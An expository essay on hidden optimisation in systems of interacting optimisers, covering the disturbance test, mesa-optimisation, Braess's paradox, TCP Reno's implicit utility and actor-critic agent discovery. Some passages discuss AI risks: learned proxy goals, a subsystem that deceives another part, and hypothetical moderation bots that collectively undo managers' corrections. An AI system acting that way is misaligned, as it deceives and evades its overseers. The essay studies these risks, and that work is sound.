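# Hidden optimisation in systems of interacting optimisers

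## What it means for a system to pursue a goal that no part was given

A system of many interacting parts can steer towards an outcome that none of the parts is aiming at. A termite colony is a standard example. A single termite cannot build a mound, and it makes little sense to describe it as trying to, yet the colony builds mounds proficiently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that assuming the goal "build a mound" helps an observer a great deal in predicting what the colony will do, but only a little in predicting what a single termite will do. Something similar can happen when the parts are drivers, pricing programs or AI models. Such a system is hard to check because the instructions of the individual parts may contain nothing that resembles what the whole is doing.

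An *optimising process* is any procedure that repeatedly changes something to raise or lower a measure. Examples include a learning algorithm that adjusts a model to reduce its errors and a driver who tries different routes to work to save time. An optimising process within a larger system is a *component* of that system. Its *written objective* is the measure that its code, reward or instructions specify. (The driver's objective is "written" only in the loose sense that he could state it if asked.) *Hidden optimisation* occurs when the whole system steers towards an outcome that is not any component's written objective. "Hidden" means only that the outcome is missing from those objectives, not that anyone is concealing it.

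### The disturbance test

People can describe any outcome as a goal after the fact. If someone drops a pack of cards, an observer can claim that whatever pattern the cards land in was the aim. The research wiki page *Defining optimization* lists this among the hard cases for any definition of an optimising system, and adds that no formal definition has yet been accepted.

An investigator can test in practice whether a system pursues a goal that no part was given. They first name the suspected outcome, then disturb the system or replace one of its parts, and watch whether the system as a whole restores that outcome.

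This test is based on Flint's essay *The ground of optimization*, which defines an optimising system as one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting points, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's simplest example is a program that computes the square root of two by adjusting a guess, x, to minimise (x² − 2)². At each step, the program calculates the slope of that expression, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a small multiple of it from x. Starting from 1, the guess gradually rises to 1.414. If someone changes the guess to 3 while the program is running, it gradually falls back to 1.414. Most software would crash or print a wrong answer if someone tampered with it like this.

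A team of builders behaves in much the same way. If a prankster removes some walls at night, the team puts them back in the morning. Rolling billiard balls do not behave this way, since shifting one a few inches will probably make the balls come to rest in quite different places.

The builders pass the test, but their optimisation is not hidden, because they all work from the blueprint. The test can show only that a system is steering towards something. To find out whether the steering is hidden, the investigator also has to compare the outcome with the components' written objectives.

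Replacing parts of a system can help locate its goal. If the outcome disappears when a particular component is removed and returns when that component is restored, the component may have the goal itself. If the outcome survives the replacement of any single component, the goal more likely lies in how the components interact. The replacement has to differ from the original in a relevant way, so swapping one builder for another with the same blueprint is uninformative.

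### Side effects, hidden optimisation and collective agency

Shoppers at a busy supermarket want to get out quickly, so each joins the checkout line that looks shortest. Over the months, their feet wear a track into the floor. The track is a *side effect*, an outcome that the system produces but does not restore when something disturbs it. If the manager lays harder tiles, the track forms more slowly, and shoppers don't tread more heavily to make up for it.

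The lines at a shop's tills stay roughly equal in length, although no shopper cares whether they are equal. When a till closes and its customers crowd into the next line, newcomers avoid that line and people at the back of it move elsewhere, until the lines are level again. An hour later, the lines are still level even though the shoppers are different. This is a harmless form of hidden optimisation, because the system as a whole restores an outcome that no component has as its objective.

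Under this test, an outcome counts as restored only if the components respond to the disturbance in a way that brings the outcome back. Shoppers respond in this way when they change lines after a till closes. If the manager polishes the floor, the track will also come back in time, but this is repetition, because people simply go on walking. They do not change how they walk when the floor gets harder.

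*Collective agency* is the property a group has when treating it as one goal-directed agent correctly predicts how it reacts to changes. The usual example is the corporation, which *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) describes as an agent in its own right and not just the sum of its members' agency. Someone who knows only that a chain of bakeries aims to sell more bread can predict that it will look for a new supplier when flour becomes expensive, will hire when a baker resigns, and may well lobby against a law that shortens opening hours. By contrast, knowing that checkout lines level out lets an observer predict little more than what happens when a till closes.

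A company is a better example of a group acting as an agent than of a hidden goal, because its managers are usually given the company's goal as part of their jobs. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026), which turns the predictive criterion into a formal definition, mentions groups with no leader or hierarchy, such as a school of fish avoiding a predator.

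Hidden optimisation and collective agency differ in degree. Flint's essay compares a ball in a valley with the same ball plus a robot whose task is to get it to the bottom. The ball alone rolls back after a push, but a barrier across the slope will stop it, whereas the robot can lift it over the barrier. Flint measures a system's robustness by how many kinds of disturbance it can undergo, and how severe they can be, before it stops returning to its target. Checkout lines rank low on this measure and companies rank high, and there is no agreed point between them at which agency begins.

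Philosophers often require more than successful prediction. The typology cites the philosopher Christian List, who holds that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. *The Hermon Moment* (2026), a paper about a collective project among AI agents, likewise notes that philosophical accounts of group agency generally require much more than coordination. The predictive criterion is weaker, but an investigator can apply it without first settling whether a group has anything like beliefs or desires.

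The disturbance test might seem too generous even for the lower grade, because the ball in the valley passes it and few people want to call a ball an optimiser. *Defining optimization* accepts this consequence and treats such systems as real but boring cases. The objection matters less for hidden optimisation, because the definition requires components that are themselves optimising processes, and a ball and a slope are not. The test does exclude a bottle cap, which nobody thinks is optimising anything. The cap keeps water in a bottle, but if someone pours out half the water, the cap does nothing to bring it back.

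### How mesa-optimisation differs

The bottle cap also appears in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term *mesa-optimisation*. Mesa-optimisation is easily confused with hidden optimisation because both involve a goal that nobody wrote down.

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser narrowly, as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. The cap runs no such search, and its designer did the searching. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through possible parameter settings for a neural network. The resulting network may also run a search, for example by predicting the results of several plans and choosing among them. Hubinger and colleagues then call the learning algorithm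 the base optimiser and the trained network the mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below".

*Risks from Learned Optimization* warns that a training process and the optimiser it produces may have different objectives. It describes an agent that learns to find the door in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and its performance in training is the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects, it might navigate skilfully to a red object instead of a door.

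In that example, the unwanted goal is inside one trained model. Hubinger and colleagues stress that "mesa-optimiser" refers to the network itself, not a smaller agent that has emerged within it. A good enough method for reading the model's internals should therefore find the goal. In hidden optimisation, the goal might not be in any single part. Studying one shopper's wishes, for instance, would not reveal a preference for checkout lines of equal length. This is one reason why making each part safe does not guarantee that the system is safe.

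The two problems can occur together, since a mesa-optimiser may be one component among many. The paper's term *behavioural objective* comes closer to what the disturbance test detects. A system's behavioural objective is the objective that its behaviour appears to optimise, whatever its internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a brick arguably has one, which is to behave like a brick, but that knowing this is not useful.

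### From the homeostat to emergent agency

Machines that could pass the disturbance test existed well before modern AI. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a device that regained its balance when someone disturbed it. Ashby's *Design for a Brain* (1952) describes four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. When a magnet moved off centre, its unit sent out a current in proportion to the deviation, and this current pushed on the magnets of the other three units. Each movement altered the currents that had produced it. Depending on the direction and strength of the connections, the magnets either settled at the centre or swung away from it faster and faster.

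Ashby then gave each unit a switch with 25 positions, each of which set the connections to different values taken from a table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, its switch began stepping through the positions, and the switch stopped only when the magnet came back. The four switches together allowed 390,625 combinations, and nothing in the machine indicated in advance which would be stable.

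In one of several tests, he ran two units and reversed the connection from the first to the second. The magnets became unstable, a switch stepped, and the new setting reversed the connection from the second unit back to the first, which cancelled out his change. In another test he tied two of three magnets together with a glass fibre, which he had not thought of doing when he built the machine. The system became unstable and then found settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre it became unstable again, so the new balance depended on the constraint.

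Ashby also trained the machine. Whenever he pushed the first magnet and the second moved the same way, he forced the third far off centre. After two rounds of this, the second magnet began to move the opposite way and kept doing so. No unit contained a rule about the second magnet's direction; Ashby supplied it, and he counted himself as part of the system.

The homeostat is only a partial example of hidden optimisation. A single unit wired to itself also recovered its balance, and every unit had a mechanism for leaving bad settings, so each part already tended towards the centre. But no part contained the joint arrangement that kept all the magnets steady at once. In *The Thinking Machine*, Haug (2016) draws the broader lesson that randomness can produce behaviour that only seems purposeful.

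Later work on AI instead examined parts whose goals conflict with the goal of the whole. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018), a series of essays from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the task of keeping an agent's parts from working against each other *subsystem alignment*. It describes an agent with two parts. One forms beliefs and aims only at accuracy, while the other acts and uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, it may start to fool the part that forms the beliefs. Demski and Garrabrant concede that real agents do not divide so neatly. They still expect trouble, because a designer has to break large tasks into smaller ones, and a part with a small task can stop serving the large one, as when an agent that builds houses creates a sub-agent that cares only about stairs.

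In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned the habit of picturing advanced AI as a single rational mind. His abstract starts instead from how people produce AI systems and what the systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. Such a service need not be an agent, but this does not rule out a large collection of services being one. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites Drexler when it suggests that group agents, such as fully automated corporations, might emerge from a market in AI services without anyone designing them.

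Hammond and colleagues call the whole subject *emergent agency*, and they separate emergent capabilities from emergent goals. An emergent capability is something the group can do and its members cannot. For example, three narrow programs, one for planning research, one for predicting the properties of molecules and one for synthesising chemicals, might together design dangerous compounds by repeated trial and error. An emergent goal is an objective that predicts the group's behaviour, however well or badly the group achieves it. Hidden optimisation concerns goals, and the three chemistry programs could have their new capability and do no harm until someone gave them a target.

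Hammond and colleagues offer a hypothetical case of emergent goals. A large social network runs a group of moderation bots, each instructed to increase user engagement or to filter out content that people dislike. Together, the bots subtly but systematically shift users' political views, although none was instructed to do so. As described, this could be either a side effect or hidden optimisation. Suppose an outside event moved users' opinions. If the bots' later choices pulled opinions back to where they had been heading, that would be hidden optimisation, and the network's managers could expect the bots to undo any correction the managers made. If opinions drifted on from their new position, the shift would be a side effect, though possibly a serious one.

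In 2025, Hammond and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence, and called discussion of such phenomena among advanced AI agents "necessarily quite speculative". They knew of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination. They knew of no collective agency among agents built on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and of no case in any AI where collective agency posed an obvious risk. A year later, *The Hermon Moment* described AI agents that followed shared conventions and passed assignments to one another over a message board, and concluded that an agent's original task was no longer enough to explain what the agent did.

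## Road traffic and internet traffic: objectives recovered by mathematics

Investigators who suspect that a system has a hidden goal usually have to guess what it is before they can test for it. For road and internet traffic, mathematicians instead derived a formula for what the whole system minimises or maximises from the rules that individual drivers or computers follow. Commuters collectively minimise a quantity that neither they nor road planners care about. The internet's classic rule for sending data favours short connections over long ones, although nobody wrote that preference into the code.

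### Potential games

A commuter who can take either of two routes will generally take the quicker one. But travel times depend on how many people use each road, so each commuter's choice changes the others' travel times. Game theorists call this a *congestion game*. It settles into a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no driver can save time by switching routes while the others keep theirs.

Martin Beckmann and two colleagues showed in *Studies in the Economics of Transportation* (1956) that finding this equilibrium amounts to solving an optimisation problem. If cars joined a road one at a time, each would face the travel time that results when only the earlier cars are there. With thousands of cars, the sum of these times is very nearly the integral of the road's delay function, which is the area under the curve of travel time against number of cars. Drivers who each minimise their own travel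 time jointly minimise the sum of these integrals across all the roads in the network.

A driver who switches roads removes the last time from the old road's list, which is the time he was spending there, and adds the time he will spend on the new road to the end of that road's list. If the switch saves him five minutes, the network's figure falls by exactly five minutes. Every selfish switch therefore lowers the figure, and since there are a finite number of ways to spread the cars over the roads, the switching eventually stops.

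Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has such a quantity. In 1996 Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory and named the quantity a *potential function*. A game that has one is a *potential game*. When a player makes a move, the function changes in step with that player's own gain, so selfish moves jointly optimise it whether or not any player knows about it.

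### Braess's example

The mathematician Dietrich Braess noticed in 1968 that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. In a standard version of his example, 4,000 drivers travel from a start to a destination through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A is narrow and takes T/100 minutes, where T is the number of cars on it. The road from A to the destination is wide and always takes 45 minutes. The route through B has the same two types of road in reverse order.

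The drivers split evenly, since otherwise some of them could save time by changing routes. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes and the drivers spend a total of 260,000 minutes on the road. The potential is lower, at 220,000. Each of the two narrow roads contributes 20,000, the integral of T/100 from 0 to 2,000, and each of the two wide roads contributes 45 × 2,000, or 90,000.

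The even split passes the disturbance test. If a detour moves 500 drivers from the route through B to the route through A, trips through A take 70 minutes and trips through B take 60. Once the detour ends, drivers move back until both routes take 65. But a planner cannot tell from this recovery what the drivers are jointly minimising, because the even split minimises both the potential and the total travel time. From this network alone, the planner could reasonably conclude that selfish drivers minimise total travel time.

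Adding a road distinguishes the two candidates. Suppose the authorities open a link from A to B that takes no time to cross. The first driver to try it takes the narrow road to A, crosses to B and joins the other narrow road, which now has 2,001 cars. His trip takes 40.01 minutes, a saving of almost 25. Others copy him until all 4,000 drivers use both narrow roads. Each road then takes 40 minutes, so every trip takes 80. No driver can shorten his trip by changing route alone, because a trip with a wide road in place of either narrow one would take 85 minutes.

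| Drivers using the link | Minutes per trip | Potential | Total travel time (driver-minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (link closed) | 65 | 220,000 | 260,000 |
| 500 (lowest possible total) | 45 by the link, 67.5 otherwise | 208,125 | 258,750 |
| 4,000 (where drivers end up) | 80 | 160,000 | 320,000 |

The potential falls each time a driver switches to the link, because it reflects only what that driver gains for himself, while the total travel time dips slightly and then climbs. The first driver to use the link saves 24.99 minutes and delays 2,000 others by a hundredth of a minute each, or 20 minutes altogether, so his switch reduces the total. The last driver to join saves 5 minutes but delays the other 3,999 by about 40 minutes altogether.

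With T cars on a narrow road, the potential is T²/200, half of the T²/100 minutes that the drivers spend there in total. On a wide road, the potential equals the total time spent. Minimising the potential therefore biases traffic towards the narrow roads, because it counts an hour on a narrow road as half an hour on a wide one. No driver or planner wants to minimise the potential itself.

A toll can change what the drivers jointly minimise. In 1920 Arthur Pigou used an example of two roads to show that drivers who choose their own routes can spread themselves inefficiently, and the standard remedy is to charge each driver for the delay he causes to others. One more car on a narrow road with T cars delays the others by about T/100 minutes in total, so the toll should be worth T/100 minutes of a driver's time. This doubles the effective cost of using a narrow road, and the potential then equals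 the total travel time. With the toll in place, only 500 drivers use the link, and the total travel time is 258,750 driver-minutes, slightly less than before the link opened.

Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?* that if travel times are linear in the number of cars, total travel time at equilibrium without tolls is at most a third higher than the best possible. In this example it is about 24% higher.

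Evidence from real cities is suggestive but harder to interpret. Congestion eased around 42nd Street in Manhattan when New York closed it for Earth Day in 1990, and traffic around Seoul sped up after the city removed the Cheonggye Expressway. In Stuttgart, new roads did not improve traffic in 1969 until the city closed a section of one of them. All three cases fit Braess's example, in which closing the link would return every trip to 65 minutes. But the improvements could also have occurred because some people stopped driving when the roads closed, a possibility Braess's example excludes by keeping the number of drivers at 4,000. After a fire destroyed a bridge in Rouen in 2012, the other bridges carried more cars, but the total number of crossings fell.

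### When a potential exists

Most games have no potential function. To see what one requires, suppose that two players each control a number, a for the first player and b for the second, and receive payoffs u₁ and u₂. How much the first player gains by nudging a upwards may depend on b, and how much the second gains by nudging b upwards may depend on a. A potential exists when these two dependencies are equal everywhere:

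∂²u₁/∂a∂b = ∂²u₂/∂a∂b

The two sides are called cross-derivatives. Cars on a road meet the condition because each car slows every other car by the same amount. A mixture of cars and lorries may not, since a lorry can slow a car more than the car slows the lorry. *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* (Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues, 2018) explains that Monderer and Shapley also allowed a looser version, in which the two sides have to match only after each player's payoff is multiplied by a positive constant. Mixed traffic can sometimes meet this looser condition.

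Matching pennies has no potential function. In this game, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a penny from the second if the sides match and pays a penny if they differ. Suppose both show heads. The second player does better by switching to tails, and then the first does better by switching to tails too. The second then does better by returning to heads, and after that so does the first, which brings them back to where they began. Each of the four switches raises the mover's payoff by two pennies, from a loss of one to a gain of one. A potential function would rise by the same amount at each switch, and so by eight over the loop. This is impossible, because it must have the same value whenever the players are in the same position.

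The same thing happens if the players adjust gradually. Let a describe the first player's strategy on a scale from −1 (always tails) to 1 (always heads), and let b describe the second player's strategy on the same scale. The first player's average payoff is then ab and the second's is −ab, so the cross-derivatives are 1 and −1. If each player moves in the direction that improves their own payoff, a changes at a rate b and b changes at a rate −a. The point (a, b) then travels round a circle centred on the equilibrium, where both players show heads half the time. If the players are pushed off this circle, they travel round a different one, with no tendency to return to the first or to approach the equilibrium.

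A game can have a potential even when its players' interests conflict. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which one player minimises x² + y² by choosing x, while the other minimises −(x² + y²) by choosing y, so one player's loss is always the other's gain. Neither player's best move depends on what the other does, so both cross-derivatives are zero and the game has the potential x² − y².

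Balduzzi and colleagues, who worked mainly at DeepMind, asked what happens when the players are neural networks. A network usually learns by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's settings to reduce its loss, the measure of its errors. This reliably leads to a low point when there is one network and one loss, but it may not when several networks interact, because reducing one network's loss can increase another's. The researchers also point out that engineers then have no single number for judging progress.

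Their method starts with a table of second derivatives. Each entry measures how a small change in one setting affects the slope that another setting's owner is following. Any square table splits in exactly one way into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part. Reversing the order of a pair of settings leaves its entry unchanged in the symmetric part and flips its sign in the antisymmetric part. Suppose the second player's setting affects the first player's slope with strength 3, while the first player's setting affects the second's slope with strength 1. The symmetric part then has 2 in both places, and the antisymmetric part has 1 in the first place and −1 in the second, so the two parts add up to 3 and 1.

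If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the networks jointly descend a single function. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (Letcher, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019) describes this function as implicit, since it need not be any network's own loss. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, the networks circle as the players of matching pennies do, and they keep one quantity constant, which in matching pennies is the size of the circle. Most games mix the two kinds of motion, so Balduzzi and colleagues designed a correction that uses the antisymmetric part to turn circling players inwards. They tested it on a small generative adversarial network, a pair of networks in which one produces imitations of real data and the other tries to detect them. The corrected version settled quickly, whereas ordinary gradient descent failed completely.

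Someone who knows the learners' equations can use this split to check whether the learners have a joint objective of this kind. It is less useful for extracting an objective from a mixed game, because the symmetric part describes the game around one point at a time, and the descriptions at different points may not fit together into one function.

### How TCP Reno sets its speed

Computers on the internet send data in small packets, and most use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) to decide how fast to send them. Early versions of TCP prevented a sender from overwhelming the receiving computer but did little to protect the network in between. As *Analytical Methods for Network Congestion Control* (Low, 2017) describes, this caused a link between the University of California, Berkeley, and a laboratory 400 yards away to slow to about 40 bits a second in October 1986, though it could carry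 32,000. Two years later, Van Jacobson published a rule that made senders slow down when the network was congested. TCP Reno is a classic version of that rule, although newer versions have replaced it on much of the internet.

Under Reno, a sender keeps a *window*, the maximum number of unacknowledged packets it may have in transit. Each time the receiver acknowledges a packet, the sender enlarges the window by 1/w, where w is the window's current size, so a full window of acknowledgements adds about one packet. Each time the network loses a packet, the sender treats the loss as a sign of congestion and halves the window. If a packet and its acknowledgement take T seconds to make the round trip, the sending rate x is about w/T packets a second.

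The speed at which a connection settles follows from balancing the increases against the decreases. Let q be the loss rate, the fraction of packets that the network loses. A packet gets through with probability 1 − q and adds 1/w to the window, or goes missing with probability q and removes w/2. On average these cancel when

(1 − q)/w = qw/2

Multiplying both sides by 2w gives 2(1 − q) = qw². Solving for q and writing xT for w gives

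q = 2/(2 + x²T²)

An economist can read this equation as a description of a shopper. A shopper goes on buying something until one more unit is worth no more than its price. If the loss rate plays the part of the price, a Reno sender behaves like a shopper for whom one more packet a second is worth 2/(2 + x²T²). Adding up these values from zero to x gives the total worth of sending at rate x, which economists call its utility:

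U(x) = (√2/T) · arctan(xT/√2)

The arctangent rises steeply at first and then flattens, so extra speed is worth little to a connection that is already fast. Kelly derived this function in *Mathematical modelling of the Internet* (2001) for a variant of the rule that behaves like m ordinary TCP connections bundled together. Reno corresponds roughly to m = 1.

### What the network maximises

So far this describes a single connection. In *Rate control in communication networks*, Kelly, Maulloo and Tan (1998) showed that, for a related family of sending rules, a network can have an "implicit objective function", which rises to its maximum as the senders adjust. Kelly's 2001 result gives a corresponding objective for rules like Reno. It is the sum of all the connections' utilities, minus a term for each link in the network. That term is the integral of the link's loss rate from zero up to the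 traffic it carries. These terms have the same form as Beckmann's sum for roads, with loss rates in place of travel times.

The proof resembles the one for drivers. A sender speeds up when one more packet a second is worth more than the loss rate along its path, and slows down when it is worth less. Either adjustment raises the network-wide figure, which has a single peak, so the senders end up at that peak whatever speeds they start from. In *A duality model of TCP and queue management algorithms* (Low, 2003), the sending computers adjust the rates, and the routers' queues adjust the congestion signals that act as prices. Together they maximise total utility within the capacity of the links.

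These results treat traffic as a smooth fluid, and Kelly's proof assumes that senders learn of congestion instantly. Real signals take time to arrive, and Kelly warns that the delay can make the system unstable. *An Empirical Validation of a Duality Model of TCP and Queue Management* (Athuraliya and Low, 2001) checked the model with simulations, which supported it.

### A preference for short connections

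Suppose two connections each lose 2% of their packets. The balance equation gives each a window of √98, or about 9.9 packets. If the first has a round trip of 50 milliseconds, it sends a full window 20 times a second, or about 198 packets a second. The second, with a round trip of 200 milliseconds, sends a full window only five times a second, or about 49 packets a second.

If both connections share one link that can carry about 247 packets a second, Reno's senders will settle at these speeds, with four-fifths of the capacity going to the shorter connection. The formula for U gives this division a total utility of about 50.5, compared with 48.8 for an equal split. The network as a whole therefore behaves as though someone had decided that the shorter connection should get more, although Reno's code contains no such decision and no sender compares its round trip with another's. The shorter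 connection gets more because windows grow faster when acknowledgements come back sooner.

The formula's total adds up connections rather than people, so someone who opens four 200-millisecond connections at once gets about 198 packets a second, as much as a neighbour with one 50-millisecond connection. A Reno sender also treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion, so, as Low's book notes, a wireless connection with random errors will be slow even when the network has plenty of room.

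The exact packet counts are approximate because they depend on the details of the model. Low's book uses a simpler utility, −2/(T²x), which leaves out the factor 1 − q. At 2% loss it predicts 200 and 50 packets a second, although the two versions' predictions diverge when losses are heavy. *Control of communication networks* (2008) uses −1/(T²x), and Kelly cautions that the constant √2 depends on features of particular TCP programs. The preference for the shorter connection does not depend on which formula is right, since all three make it four times as fast as the longer one.

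A more basic objection is that finding an implied utility may be too easy. Low's book argues that any reasonable TCP design implies one, as long as the congestion signal for a path is the sum of the signals for its links. If so, we learn less from the fact that Reno has a utility function than from the function's shape, because a different sending rule can imply a different preference. TCP Vegas, for example, responds to packets waiting in queues instead of lost packets, and its implied utility is a constant multiplied by log x. This formula does not include round-trip time, so Low concludes that Vegas does not discriminate against long connections.

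Researchers can also test for the preference by replacing the rule. *An Evaluation of BBR and its variants* (2019) simulated connections with different round trips sharing a bottleneck, and reports that shorter connections got more of the capacity under Reno while longer ones got more under BBR, a sending rule that Google developed. A second version of BBR made the imbalance much smaller. Since changing the senders' rule reversed the preference, it cannot have come from the cables and routers alone. Receivers can also cheat under the original BBR by deliberately delaying their acknowledgements, which makes them look further away and gets them their data faster.

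Changing Reno itself can remove the preference. Kelly considers making the window's growth proportional to T², which gives long connections enough extra growth to make up for their slower acknowledgements. The round-trip time then drops out of the balance equation, and the two connections above would run at the same speed. Kelly adds that the change may make the network less stable when signals take time to arrive.

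Jacobson's rule was never secret, but about a decade passed before researchers showed mathematically what it was maximising. Kelly observes that engineers generally know the small-scale rules of a communication network, because they wrote them, but not the large-scale consequences.

Whether either system has a "goal" is partly a matter of taste. Kelly compares the internet to a network of electrical resistors, in which the random motion of electrons produces the pattern of voltages that wastes the least heat for a given current. Nobody would call this the electrons' goal. Unlike electrons, drivers and TCP senders adjust their behaviour in response to results, and the recovered formulas predict how they will react to a new road or a new connection. But neither system can make a sacrifice now for a gain later. The potential correctly predicts that Braess's drivers will use the link, even though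 each would save 15 minutes if they all stayed off it.

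## Actor and critic: two learners that together pursue a third goal

In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect more of it. A common family of methods, called *actor-critic*, divides this work between two learners. The critic learns to predict how much reward each action will bring, and the actor learns to choose the actions for which the critic predicts the most. Together they maximise reward, although neither learner's written objective is to do so.

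Engineers divide the work between an actor and a critic because individual rewards are often noisy or rare. InformIT's *Reinforcement Learning* explains that the critic's learned signal can be more informative for the actor than the rewards themselves. Engineers build the pair to get more reward, so researchers know its goal in advance. This makes actor-critic a convenient test case for checking whether a formal method correctly identifies that goal.

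### A greenhouse with two learners

Suppose an actor-critic system controls a greenhouse vent. Each morning the actor sends the command "open", which keeps the greenhouse cool, or "close", which lets it get hot. The grower has planted lettuce, which grows better in cool conditions, so the system receives a reward of 3 after a cool day and 1 after a hot one.

The critic keeps one prediction for each command. At the end of each day, it takes the command that the actor sent and moves that command's prediction halfway towards the reward that arrived. The actor sends the command with the higher prediction but occasionally tries the other. Eventually the predictions settle at 3 for "open" and 1 for "close", and the actor sends "open" almost every day.

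Then an electrician connects the vent's motor backwards. "Open" now closes the vent and earns 1, while "close" opens it and earns 3.

| Day after the rewiring | Command | Reward | Prediction for "open" | Prediction for "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Open | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | Open | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | Open | 1 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | Open | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 4 | Close (a trial) | 3 | 1.25 | 2 |
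| 5 | Close | 3 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Close | 3 | 1.25 | 2.75 |

For three days, only the critic changes. Its prediction for "open" falls towards 1 but stays slightly above it, so the actor would keep sending "open" if it never experimented. On the fourth day, the actor tries "close", and the critic doubles its prediction for that command. From then on the actor sends "close", and the greenhouse is cool again.

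The pair therefore passes the disturbance test, but its recovery doesn't show whether it was restoring the cool temperature or the reward. To distinguish these, suppose the electrician never came and the grower instead replaced the lettuce with melons, so that hot days earn 3 and cool days earn 1. The rewards for the two commands swap exactly as before, and every number in the table stays the same, but this time the pair ends up heating the greenhouse. The pair was therefore steering towards reward, and had kept the greenhouse cool only because cool days earned more.

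Both learners have to adapt for this to work. If the critic's predictions are frozen at 3 and 1 before the rewiring, the actor keeps sending "open" and earning 1 a day, because "open" still has the highest prediction. If the actor's command is instead fixed at "open", the critic's prediction for "open" falls to 1 and its errors disappear, while the reward stays at 1. In each case the learner that can still adapt meets its written objective, but the pair earns less than it could.

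### Where the reward appears in the code

The critic's code refers to the reward every day, but as the target of a prediction, not as a quantity to maximise. If R is the reward and Y is the critic's prediction for the command that the actor sent, the critic maximises −(R − Y)². A critic that predicts 1 when the reward is 1 scores as well as one that predicts 3 when the reward is 3, and doubling every reward would not improve the critic's score once it had learned the new values.

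The actor maximises Y, the prediction itself. If a fault made the critic predict a reward of 10 for a command that breaks the vent, the actor would send that command.

Some actor-critic programs separate the two objectives less cleanly, because the critic gives the actor the difference between the actual reward and the predicted reward. The reward itself is then part of the signal from which the actor learns. The claim that neither part maximises reward is easiest to defend for the version described here, in which the actor receives only predictions.

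The word "goal" fits this pair better than it fits road traffic. Most actor-critic systems act over many steps, and their critics learn to predict total future reward, usually giving less weight to distant rewards. An actor that follows these predictions can accept a low reward now to reach a higher one later, which Braess's drivers could not do.

### An incentive that the diagram misses

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) tries to turn this kind of reasoning into a general procedure. It defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. This excludes a rock that happens to block a pipe, just as the disturbance test excludes a bottle cap. It also excludes a thermostat, because if someone converted the heater into a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in cold weather. The thermostat and its designers together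 count as an agent, because the designers would have built the thermostat differently had they known about the conversion. For the same reason, the paper generally counts a training process as an agent but not the finished network it leaves behind.

Their procedure uses a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that produces its value. In the greenhouse, the wiring is part of the mechanism for temperature, the choice of crop sets the mechanism for reward, and the actor's policy is the mechanism for the command. An investigator changes one mechanism, holds all but one of the others fixed, and checks whether the remaining one changes in response.

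When the wiring changes, the critic's predictions change. If the investigator holds those predictions fixed, the actor does not respond to the wiring, so the wiring influences the actor only through the critic. The procedure correctly identifies two agents with different objectives. It can also distinguish means from ends, because if the investigator makes the reward independent of temperature, the critic stops responding to the wiring, which shows that temperature mattered only for its effect on the reward.

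*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) examines when an agent has a reason to influence a particular variable. The agent has an *instrumental control incentive* if it could gain or lose by choosing its effect on that variable independently of its other effects. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through the variable, to the agent's own utility. An investigator can therefore look for incentives without knowing any of the numbers, though the result covers only diagrams with a single decision.

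In the actor-critic diagram, each learner has its own decision and its own utility. The actor's command affects the temperature, which affects the reward, which affects the critic's utility. This path through the temperature starts at the actor's decision but ends at the critic's utility. Neither learner's decision affects its own utility through the temperature, because the actor's utility depends on the command and the critic's prediction, and the critic's decision affects its utility through its predictions. (The critic does influence the actor by changing the actor's policy, but this test considers only paths between variables, not between mechanisms.) An investigator who looked for an incentive one learner at a time would conclude that neither has any reason to control the temperature.

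In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this problem using a diagram in which only the critic makes a decision. Applied to that diagram, the test implies that the system is not trying to influence the state of the world or the reward. Kenton and colleagues agree that this is wrong and attribute the error to the diagram, which does not treat the actor as an agent. The correct diagram has two agents, so the single-decision test does not apply to it. They also drew a simpler diagram that omits the critic and has one path from action to state to reward. The test does detect the incentive there, but they gave no argument for why an investigator may use the simpler diagram.

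### From two learners to one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues make that argument, starting with a *causal game*, a causal diagram that marks which variables are decisions and who makes them. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) introduced this framework, along with a general way to specify how a rational player sets its policy in response to everything else in the game.

Their definition of an agent uses the simplest such specification. A player's context is the settings of all the other mechanisms. The player responds rationally to a utility if its policy maximises the expected value of that utility in every possible context. A vent controller that always sends "open" does the best thing for lettuce under the original wiring, but it fails the definition because it would still send "open" after the rewiring, which is a different context.

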